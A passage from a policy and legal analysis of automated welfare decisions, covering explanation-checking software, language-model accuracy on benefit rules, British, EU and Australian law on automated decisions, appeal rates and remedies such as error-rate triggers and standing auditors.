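We can infer less from these cases about what happens when a learned model decides how much someone receives. The learned models in the Dutch and British cases only chose whom to check. Idaho set budgets with a formula fitted to past data, but a person could recompute a budget with a calculator. If an agency set budgets with a model like Rotterdam's, a participant could neither redo the calculation nor compare it with a statute, and interpretability would matter much more than it has so far.

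### Checking the explanation against the law

An explanation can also be legally inadequate, regardless of what the model did. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla built a program to detect such explanations in notices from CalFresh, California's food-benefit programme. The program is neuro-symbolic, meaning that it combines a neural network with formal logic.

A language model translates the CalFresh regulations into logical rules, each with a reference to its source, and then translates the county's explanation into the same vocabulary. A solver, a program that tests whether a set of statements can all be true together, checks for contradictions between the explanation, the facts of the case and the law. If it finds one, it lists the provisions involved.

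In one real case, San Diego County ended a man's benefits because his income was too high. He had $728.11 a month in wages and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits:

$$728.11 + 1{,}950.30 = 2{,}678.41$$

This was above the limit of $2,082, so the solver accepted the explanation. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the same explanation, the solver found a contradiction and flagged the income rule.

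The program was tested on 50 cases, each with its real outcome and again with the opposite one. It classified 97.7% of them correctly. It was worse at identifying the right provision, scoring from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship on a measure that penalises both missed and superfluous provisions, where 1 is perfect.

The test was easy, since a real county is unlikely to tell someone that he qualified because his income was too high. Real notices are more likely to be vague or to rely on a requirement that the law does not contain. Each case in this part of the test also depended on a single provision. The program checks the explanation rather than the decision, so it would not have detected an error if the $1,950.30 had belonged to another man.

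Agencies could still run such a check before they send a notice, when it could prevent harm. It might have caught a Robodebt letter that openly based a debt on average income, because the law required fortnightly earnings. But the department's letters did not explain the averaging, so there would have been little to check. The paper acknowledges that discretion is another problem. A duty to consider all of a person's circumstances, which Australia's penalty software omitted, is hard to express as a logical rule.

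### Language models in benefit decisions

Language models are already good at calculating benefits. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026) tests them on American taxes and benefits for 100 households. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol had the highest score for exact answers, 95.0%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 93.7%. This is impressive for a family that wants a rough idea of its entitlement, but an agency that calculated a million amounts with 95% accuracy would get about 50,000 wrong.

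A benefits agency has little reason to risk having a language model apply fixed rules, because ordinary software can apply them the same way every time. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) makes this argument after testing eight language models on 225 scenarios in which a rule's exception has its own exception, as is common in benefit law. The models made systematic errors. The paper recommends having a language model draft the rules and a conventional program apply them, which is also how the authors' own product works. Stronger models have come out since the test in spring 2026, so the error rates are probably out of date, but the recommended design still has the advantage that a lawyer can read the rules.

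Decisions that need judgement are harder to test because there are no known correct answers to compare them with. *Street-Level AI* (2025) compared language models with caseworkers and with established vulnerability scores in deciding which homeless people should get help first. It also examined whether each model gave consistent answers and agreed with the other models. This check is close to the disagreement test of Freiesleben and colleagues, and an agency could run it on individual cases without access to the models' internals. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) used 100 questions about benefit eligibility to measure whether a model's answer depends on who seems to be asking. Agencies should repeat this counterfactual test for discrimination whenever they change models.

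American states are under pressure to reduce errors in food benefit payments quickly. From October 2027, most states with too high an error rate will have to cover part of the programme's cost. The threshold is 6%, and the national rate was 10.62% in the 2025 fiscal year, according to *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake, 2026). Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have already invested in AI that flags possible problems in cases.

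The flags could help claimants, because underpayments count as errors too. But auditors calculate the error rate from a sample of households that receive benefits, as Chohlas-Wood describes. The sample leaves out families the state wrongly refuses. A state could therefore lower its error rate by demanding more documents from everyone the software flags and turning away those who cannot produce them.

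## Laws and institutions for challenging automated decisions

The claimant with a risk score of 0.75 needed to see the wage record that the agency had wrongly matched to her, and then to reach someone who could stop the investigation. Her legal right to do either depends on where she lives, and often on whether an official took part in the decision. British and EU data protection law mainly protects people when a computer made the decision alone. Australian law lets her appeal to a tribunal but gives her almost no right to learn that software was involved. None of these laws clearly requires an agency that loses to one claimant to correct the same error for everyone else.

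### Britain's rules on solely automated decisions

Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR has provided safeguards for people subject to significant decisions made entirely by computer. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, lists the main ones: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention, and a way to contest the result. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the old law banned such decisions with narrow exceptions, while the new one mostly allows them if the safeguards are in place. Ministers can change the safeguards by regulation, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*.

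According to the law firm Wiggin, the rules apply only when a system makes a decision about a person, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and no human was meaningfully involved.

Universal Credit's monthly calculation probably meets all three. If Article 22C had existed in 2018, the mother who was left with an award of £60 because her two wages fell into one assessment period could have asked an official to look at it. But the official would have had to apply the same regulations and would have arrived at £60 again. Human intervention helps when the computer has misapplied a rule or used a wrong record, but in her case the rule itself needed to change.

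Article 22C does not apply if an official is meaningfully involved, even if the software strongly influenced the result. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has tried to stop agencies from exploiting this with token reviewers. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the regulator's draft guidance requires a reviewer who understands the basis of the automated output and has real authority to override it. The Serbian social workers who thought they could not overrule the Social Card registry would not meet that requirement.

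The British staff who review requests for benefit advances are harder to classify. They can approve or decline a request, but the department hides the model's score from them, so they cannot understand or challenge it. The department has a good reason to hide it, since a high score might bias a reviewer, and the staff probably do make their own decisions. But an applicant may still wait longer because the model flagged her request, and Article 22C probably does not entitle her to know that.

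Huq would fill this gap with an older doctrine, the duty of public authorities to make reasonable inquiries. It dates from *Tameside*, a 1970s case in which an education minister overrode a council's plan to keep its grammar schools because he doubted that it could select pupils in time after teachers threatened not to cooperate. Lord Diplock held that the minister had not found out whether the council could manage without the teachers' cooperation. Huq argues that an authority relying heavily on an AI recommendation must inquire into the system's suitability and reliability, as well as the facts of the case.

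This would be fairly weak protection. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. An authority that had written a bias check but never run it, as Rotterdam did, would be vulnerable, but one that had tested its model and got mediocre results would probably be safe. The claimant would also have to find out what the authority had checked, and pay for a court case.

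The regulator must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which it was expected to publish later in 2026, according to Burges Salmon (2026). *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, describes the law as "patchy and confused", warns that people will be left without redress, and calls for an AI bill and a new regulator. A regulator limited to AI would have no authority over the program that calculates Universal Credit, because that program only applies fixed rules.

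### EU rulings on scores and explanations

The EU has kept the general ban that Britain gave up. Article 22 of its GDPR prohibits solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, unless a contract requires them, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises them with suitable safeguards. Benefit agencies usually need such a law, so much of a claimant's protection depends on the terms of her country's legislation.

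In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it.

The same reasoning could apply to a welfare agency. If caseworkers refuse nearly everyone with a high score, a court might treat the score as the decision, even if the caseworkers formally make it. This would close part of the gap in the British rules. Scores that only trigger an investigation would be harder to challenge, because the claimant would have to show that being investigated affects her seriously enough. The Hague court accepted a similar argument about SyRI's risk reports.

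In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, a phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that the court upheld the right to a genuine explanation and held that a complex description of the algorithm does not count as one. The customer must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. The court suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which says how different data would have changed the result, might be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Such a procedure would have helped Idaho's participants when the state refused to let them copy a publisher's booklet.

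Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when an official made the final decision. If an authority relies on a high-risk AI system and the decision significantly harms a person's health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The Act classes systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits. But the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so people in the position of Robodebt's or MiDAS's victims could not use Article 86, though a recipient in Rotterdam might have been able to.

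Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems of this kind until as late as December 2027. Article 86 is outside the chapter that the proposal would delay, but that chapter defines which systems are high-risk. A claimant who invokes Article 86 before that chapter applies may therefore face a dispute over whether the right covers any system yet.

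### Australia's promised framework and Chaney's bill

Australia has no general law on automated decisions. Chaney (2026), in *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*, writes that agencies are instead subject to administrative law, which requires them to act lawfully and explain their decisions. They also have a voluntary guide from the Ombudsman and a mandatory policy on AI, but the policy does not cover most automated systems because they contain no AI.

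The Australian government has been considering a law on automated decisions since the royal commission recommended one in 2023. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of Automated decision-making by government* (2024) asked the public about options such as telling people when software had decided their case, publishing statistics, checking systems regularly, and letting a human fix errors. On 20 July 2026 the government promised to "develop a framework". Its *AI Consumer safety priorities* puts the Attorney-General in charge but doesn't say what the framework will contain or give a timetable. Fraser, a law academic, points out that the promise repeats a recommendation made three years earlier.

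Meanwhile, a similar problem had arisen in aged care, where an assessor examines an older person and enters the findings into a program that determines the level of support. For most of a year, nobody could override the result. A reviewer could only reassess the person and re-enter the answers, which could take up to 90 days. Chaney reports that the government planned a similar system for disability support, in which even the tribunal could only order a new assessment. Idaho's hearing officers had likewise lacked the power to change care budgets.

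Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill on automated decision-making on 7 September 2026. In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), she says that it took complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and a Senate revolt to get the aged care program changed, and that officials can still correct only results that are "clearly incorrect". Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that the bill would carry out both of the royal commission's recommendations on automation.

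According to the parliamentary tracking site OPAX (2026), the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026 would require agencies to assess risks before automating, notify affected people and give them a meaningful explanation, and make sure a human could override high-risk systems. Agencies generally could not automate discretionary judgements. The Ombudsman would audit systems, and a public register would list them. The register alone would be a considerable change, because at least 23 agencies were using automated decisions and only four explicitly said so on their websites, according to an article on Kate Chaney MP's website (2026).

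The ban on automating discretion in Chaney's bill would have applied directly to Australia's job-seeker penalties, where software cancelled payments without the individual judgement that parliament had required. The bill would have done less about Robodebt, which was already unlawful, although an Ombudsman with a duty to audit might have noticed this sooner. The bill began its second reading on the day Chaney introduced it, and OPAX records no vote. Labor has a majority in the House of Representatives, so the bill cannot pass there without government support.

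| What a claimant gets | Britain, Article 22C | EU, GDPR and AI Act | Australia now | Chaney's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that software decided | Yes, if it decided alone | Yes, if it decided alone | No general right | Yes |
| Explanation | Information about the decision | The logic applied to her data; the AI's role, under Article 86 | Reasons, under administrative law | A meaningful explanation |
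| Human review | On request, if software decided alone | The same, or other safeguards in national law | Internal review, but some systems cannot be overridden | Override for high-risk systems |
| Way to contest | Yes, alongside benefit appeals | Yes, alongside national appeals | Tribunal, for final decisions | Keeps existing reviews |
| Outside audit | Data protection regulator | Data protection authorities | Ombudsman may investigate | Ombudsman audits systems |
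| Correction for others | No general duty | No general duty | Tribunal can refer systemic problems | Possible through Ombudsman's reviews |

### Carney's stress test

Carney, the former tribunal member, tests Australia's reforms by imagining a future scheme with all of Robodebt's features except its illegality, and a variant that uses sophisticated machine learning. A court could not end the first scheme by finding it unlawful, so the other safeguards would have to work. He asks four questions about them.

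Carney thinks people might learn that the automation existed but not how it worked. An amendment to the Privacy Act that takes effect on 10 December 2026 requires organisations to disclose in their privacy policies that they use personal information in significant automated decisions, but they do not have to describe the method. Details in Cabinet documents would remain exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and people have to suspect something before they make a request. Even in Robodebt, whose basic method was widely known by 2017, the lawyers who brought the Federal Court cases did not know its finer details.

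People affected by automated decisions could formally seek review. The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal in October 2024, and Carney believes that the reforms have ended agencies' tactic of losing quietly in private hearings. But agencies can still keep a case from review by not making a final "decision", the legal term for what a tribunal can examine. For example, unemployed people cannot appeal the result of the tool that assigns them to different levels of employment support, even though it affects whether they can meet the conditions for their benefit.

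Carney would change the law to cover that tool but not the risk scores that select people for fraud investigations. He reasons that a score has no more effect than a human investigator's choice of which file to open. But these investigations can be intrusive. Rotterdam's investigators reportedly went through people's laundry. A person selected because of her poor Dutch also has reason to complain about the selection itself. Still, his alternative, strict regulation of the scoring system as a whole, would probably protect more people than individual appeals against scores, provided the regulator did its job.

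One person's review could now lead to wider action, because the tribunal's president can refer a systemic problem to ministers, to the department and to the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body. The department then has three months to report what it has done. Carney calls this a considerable advance, but nothing guarantees that the department will fix the problem. The first referral went to the council in December 2024, and the council declined to hold an inquiry in March 2025. Even with the reforms, the tribunal neither detected nor referred the unlawful job-seeker penalties.

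That first referral came from the apportionment case, which also bears on Carney's last question, whether exposure would lead to a remedy. For years, Centrelink had miscalculated benefits when someone's pay period overlapped two benefit fortnights, producing at least 100,000 wrong payments, some too high and some too low. After the tribunal's ruling in 2024, the department suspended recovery of the affected debts reasonably promptly. Parliament then resolved the matter with a retrospective law and a compensation scheme that Carney considers arbitrary. If Robodebt had been exposed early, it might have ended the same way.

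His answers are therefore mostly discouraging. He concludes that the public should have access to the code of any algorithm used in welfare, with no exception for trade secrets. If no company will sell on those terms, he thinks the government should build its own software, even if that costs more. Chaney's more cautious policy paper proposes publishing how each system works, including its weights, with limited exceptions for commercial secrets and for details that people could use to game the system.

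Carney also concludes that disclosure and appeals will not be enough without a regulator that can investigate on its own initiative and enforce its findings. He wants the regulator to look at harm instead of using risk tiers like those in the EU's Act and Chaney's bill. An official might have rated the apportionment calculation low-risk because its errors were typically small in any one fortnight, even though they built up over years. But a regulator still has to decide where to look first, and it could meet much of Carney's objection to risk tiers by counting the people affected. An error of A$5 a fortnight for 100,000 people comes to A$13 million a year.

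Carney's case for total disclosure is strongest for hand-written rules and for tools that assign people to services. It is weaker for the exact weights of a fraud model, because inspection by an independent body would protect claimants almost as well as full disclosure would.

### How few people appeal

Carney calculates that about one Robodebt decision in 2,000 reached external review, a slightly lower rate than the royal commission's count of rulings implies. The share of people who appeal varies widely between systems.

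| System | Decisions | Appeals | Share appealed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 794,000 debts | About 545 rulings | 0.07% | Government lost 79% |
| Michigan fraud findings | 67,739 | 4,955 | 7% | Judges upheld 8% |
| Idaho care budgets, per year | About 3,600 | 352–529 | 10–15% | Not known |
| South African grant refusals, April 2022 | 2.5 million | 1.17 million | 47% | Applicants lose about 99% (2026 figure) |

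The comparison is rough. Idaho's figure includes people whose budgets had not fallen, and many of South Africa's refusals were presumably correct. But the share of decisions that appeals change is simply:

$$\text{share changed} = \text{share appealed} \times \text{share won}$$

This gives about 0.05% for Robodebt, just under 7% for Michigan and 0.5% for South Africa. An easy appeal process did not help much where applicants could not submit evidence, nor did a sympathetic tribunal where hardly anyone reached it.

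Social security reviews are free in Australia, so fees cannot explain Robodebt's low appeal rate. Carney blames the steps before the tribunal. A recipient had to ask the original decision-maker to reconsider, then go through an internal review. The department allowed itself 49 days for that review and sometimes took much longer. It also delayed issuing the formal decisions that people needed to appeal externally. Nobody knows how many people gave up before reaching the tribunal, because the department did not label its Robodebt files. Staff preparing evidence for the royal commission had to find the tribunal cases by searching files for suspiciously steady earnings, and could not feasibly do the same for internal reviews.

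There is little direct evidence on who appeals. Research on other dealings with government finds that paperwork deters people more if they have less money, education or confidence with officials. Carney notes that nobody has yet demonstrated this for Australian appeals, but it probably applies to appeals as well, given the trouble that claimants in Idaho and Michigan had with their notices. Carney also cites research showing that compulsory internal review reduces the number of tribunal appeals in Britain too.

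Legal help matters most in cases that could change a system. Few people with a debt of a few thousand dollars could pay for a Federal Court case like Masterton's or Amato's, or for litigation on the scale of the Idaho case. Carney warns that no law stops a future government from barring legal aid commissions from bringing public-interest cases, and that no law guarantees funding for those cases.

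A few appeals can reveal a serious fault. At its height, Robodebt produced 20,000 new debts a week. If one in 2,000 recipients had appealed, the tribunal would have received ten cases a week, all about the same calculation. Those appeals would have corrected almost none of the debts, but they would have been more than enough to alert anyone required to review the cases.

### Remedies that do not rely on each victim

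Several safeguards can protect people who never appeal. The costs below are rough estimates based on the cases.

| Remedy | Source of harm it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Legal sign-off before launch | Unlawful rule | A legal opinion, some delay, and savings lost if the answer is no |
| Error rate that suspends a system | Bad data, faulty models and misapplied rules | About four staff to check 400 cases a month, plus checks lost during a suspension |
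| Published tribunal decisions | Appeals that help only one person | About seven staff to anonymise decisions |
| Standing auditor | Opaque models and hidden discrimination | Perhaps half a year of work per system |
| Pause on recovery during a dispute | Burden of proof on the claimant | Late repayment, and some money never recovered |

Legal sign-off is the easiest safeguard to put in place. The Solicitor-General's opinion that ended income averaging took only weeks to obtain once the government asked for it, and a similar opinion in early 2015 could have prevented the scheme. The opinion has to come from outside the department, because Social Services obtained a favourable one internally. Lawyers also need to review the scheme again whenever the law changes, or they would miss cases like the job-seeker penalties. Sign-off does not prevent harm from rules that are lawful but harsh, so it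 would not have stopped the Dutch all-or-nothing repayments, which the highest court upheld for years.

Carney thinks public hearings before an independent body, similar to those for planning permission, would probably be an adequate safeguard before an automated scheme is launched. But he considers them politically unrealistic because of the cost and delay, and because governments keep large savings measures secret until the budget. He suggests starting such schemes as trials that the government can still change. A trial would have been worthwhile in Australia only if ministers had not already counted the savings.

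An error-rate trigger would suspend a system automatically once too many of its decisions turned out to be wrong. Suppose an independent team takes a random sample of 400 decisions a month and finds that 10% are wrong. The margin of error is:

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{400}} \approx 0.03$$

The true rate is then probably between 7% and 13%, which is precise enough to act on. British officials said that correcting an award by hand took an hour and a half. At that rate, the checks would take 600 hours a month. The sample has to include refusals, or the agency could improve its results by turning away more people. It also has to be random rather than drawn from appeals, because people with the strongest cases are more likely to appeal.

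Michigan's automatic fraud findings would have exceeded any plausible limit within a month. But a limit works only if reviewers check decisions against the law and the evidence, not against the agency's own rules. If reviewers had accepted the South African government's definition of income, a limit would never have stopped its bank check.

Australia already has a weak form of this remedy. Services Australia, which runs Centrelink, has promised to pause systems that no longer meet its assurance requirements, but it decides for itself whether they meet them. The employment department took ten months to pause unlawful penalties after it recognised the problem, according to the Ombudsman's findings cited by Carney. It also chose when to restart them, despite objections reported by Brookes. A useful trigger therefore needs an outside body to approve the restart. The drawback is that an agency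 cannot use a paused system to catch genuine overpayments.

Publishing tribunal decisions lets claimants draw on earlier successful cases. The new Australian tribunal can publish anonymised rulings, but it rarely does so in benefit cases. It finalised 4,358 social security cases in its first eight and a half months and had published only 104 decisions by the end of July 2025, about 2%. If anonymising a ruling takes two hours, publishing all of them would require roughly seven full-time employees. Publication will not help claimants if the rulings are wrong, as Dutch rulings on childcare allowance were for years.

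The tribunal could get much of the benefit by counting similar cases. Ministers and journalists would have learned more from a monthly table showing that the department had lost 80% of the disputes over averaged income than from a hundred separate judgments. For this, the department would have to label its files by the method it used, which Centrelink did not do.

A standing auditor can find faults that neither claimants nor tribunals see, such as the unequal effects of the Dutch student-grant checks. The investigation of those checks took about half a year. At that speed, ten teams would need almost 14 years to audit the 275 systems that the New South Wales ombudsman counted in use or planned, so an auditor would have to concentrate on the systems affecting the most people. Staff with enough technical skill are also expensive. Fraser considers the A$29.9 million that Australia's AI Safety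 Institute received for four years much too little for its duties, though these are broader than such an auditor's.

An auditor with money and powers may still not use them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman already had strong powers in 2017 but left doubts about Robodebt's legality out of its published report. A 2025 law now obliges officials to assist the Ombudsman, but requiring the auditor to publish its own view of a system's legality would address the 2017 failure more directly.

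Pausing recovery does not make a decision more accurate, but it limits what a wrong one costs while the argument continues. For the invented Australian student with a false debt of A$3,900, a six-month pause would cost the government about A$98 at an interest rate of 5%:

$$3{,}900 \times 0.05 \times 0.5 = 97.50$$

Meanwhile, the student keeps her rent money. Some people who do owe money would dispute their debts just to gain time, and a few would never pay. Continuing a disputed benefit costs more than delaying a debt. If Arkansas had kept Benjamin Taylor's care at 137 hours a month until his hearing, it would have paid for about another 50 hours a month, and probably could not have recovered the money if he lost. The state should bear that risk because he stood to lose care he needed every day.

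If a pause starts only when someone complains, it doesn't cover people who never opened the letter. Agencies can avoid this by pausing debt recovery for everyone affected after one adverse ruling, as Australia did in the apportionment case. The software also has to apply the pause in time, which Arkansas's software did not always do.
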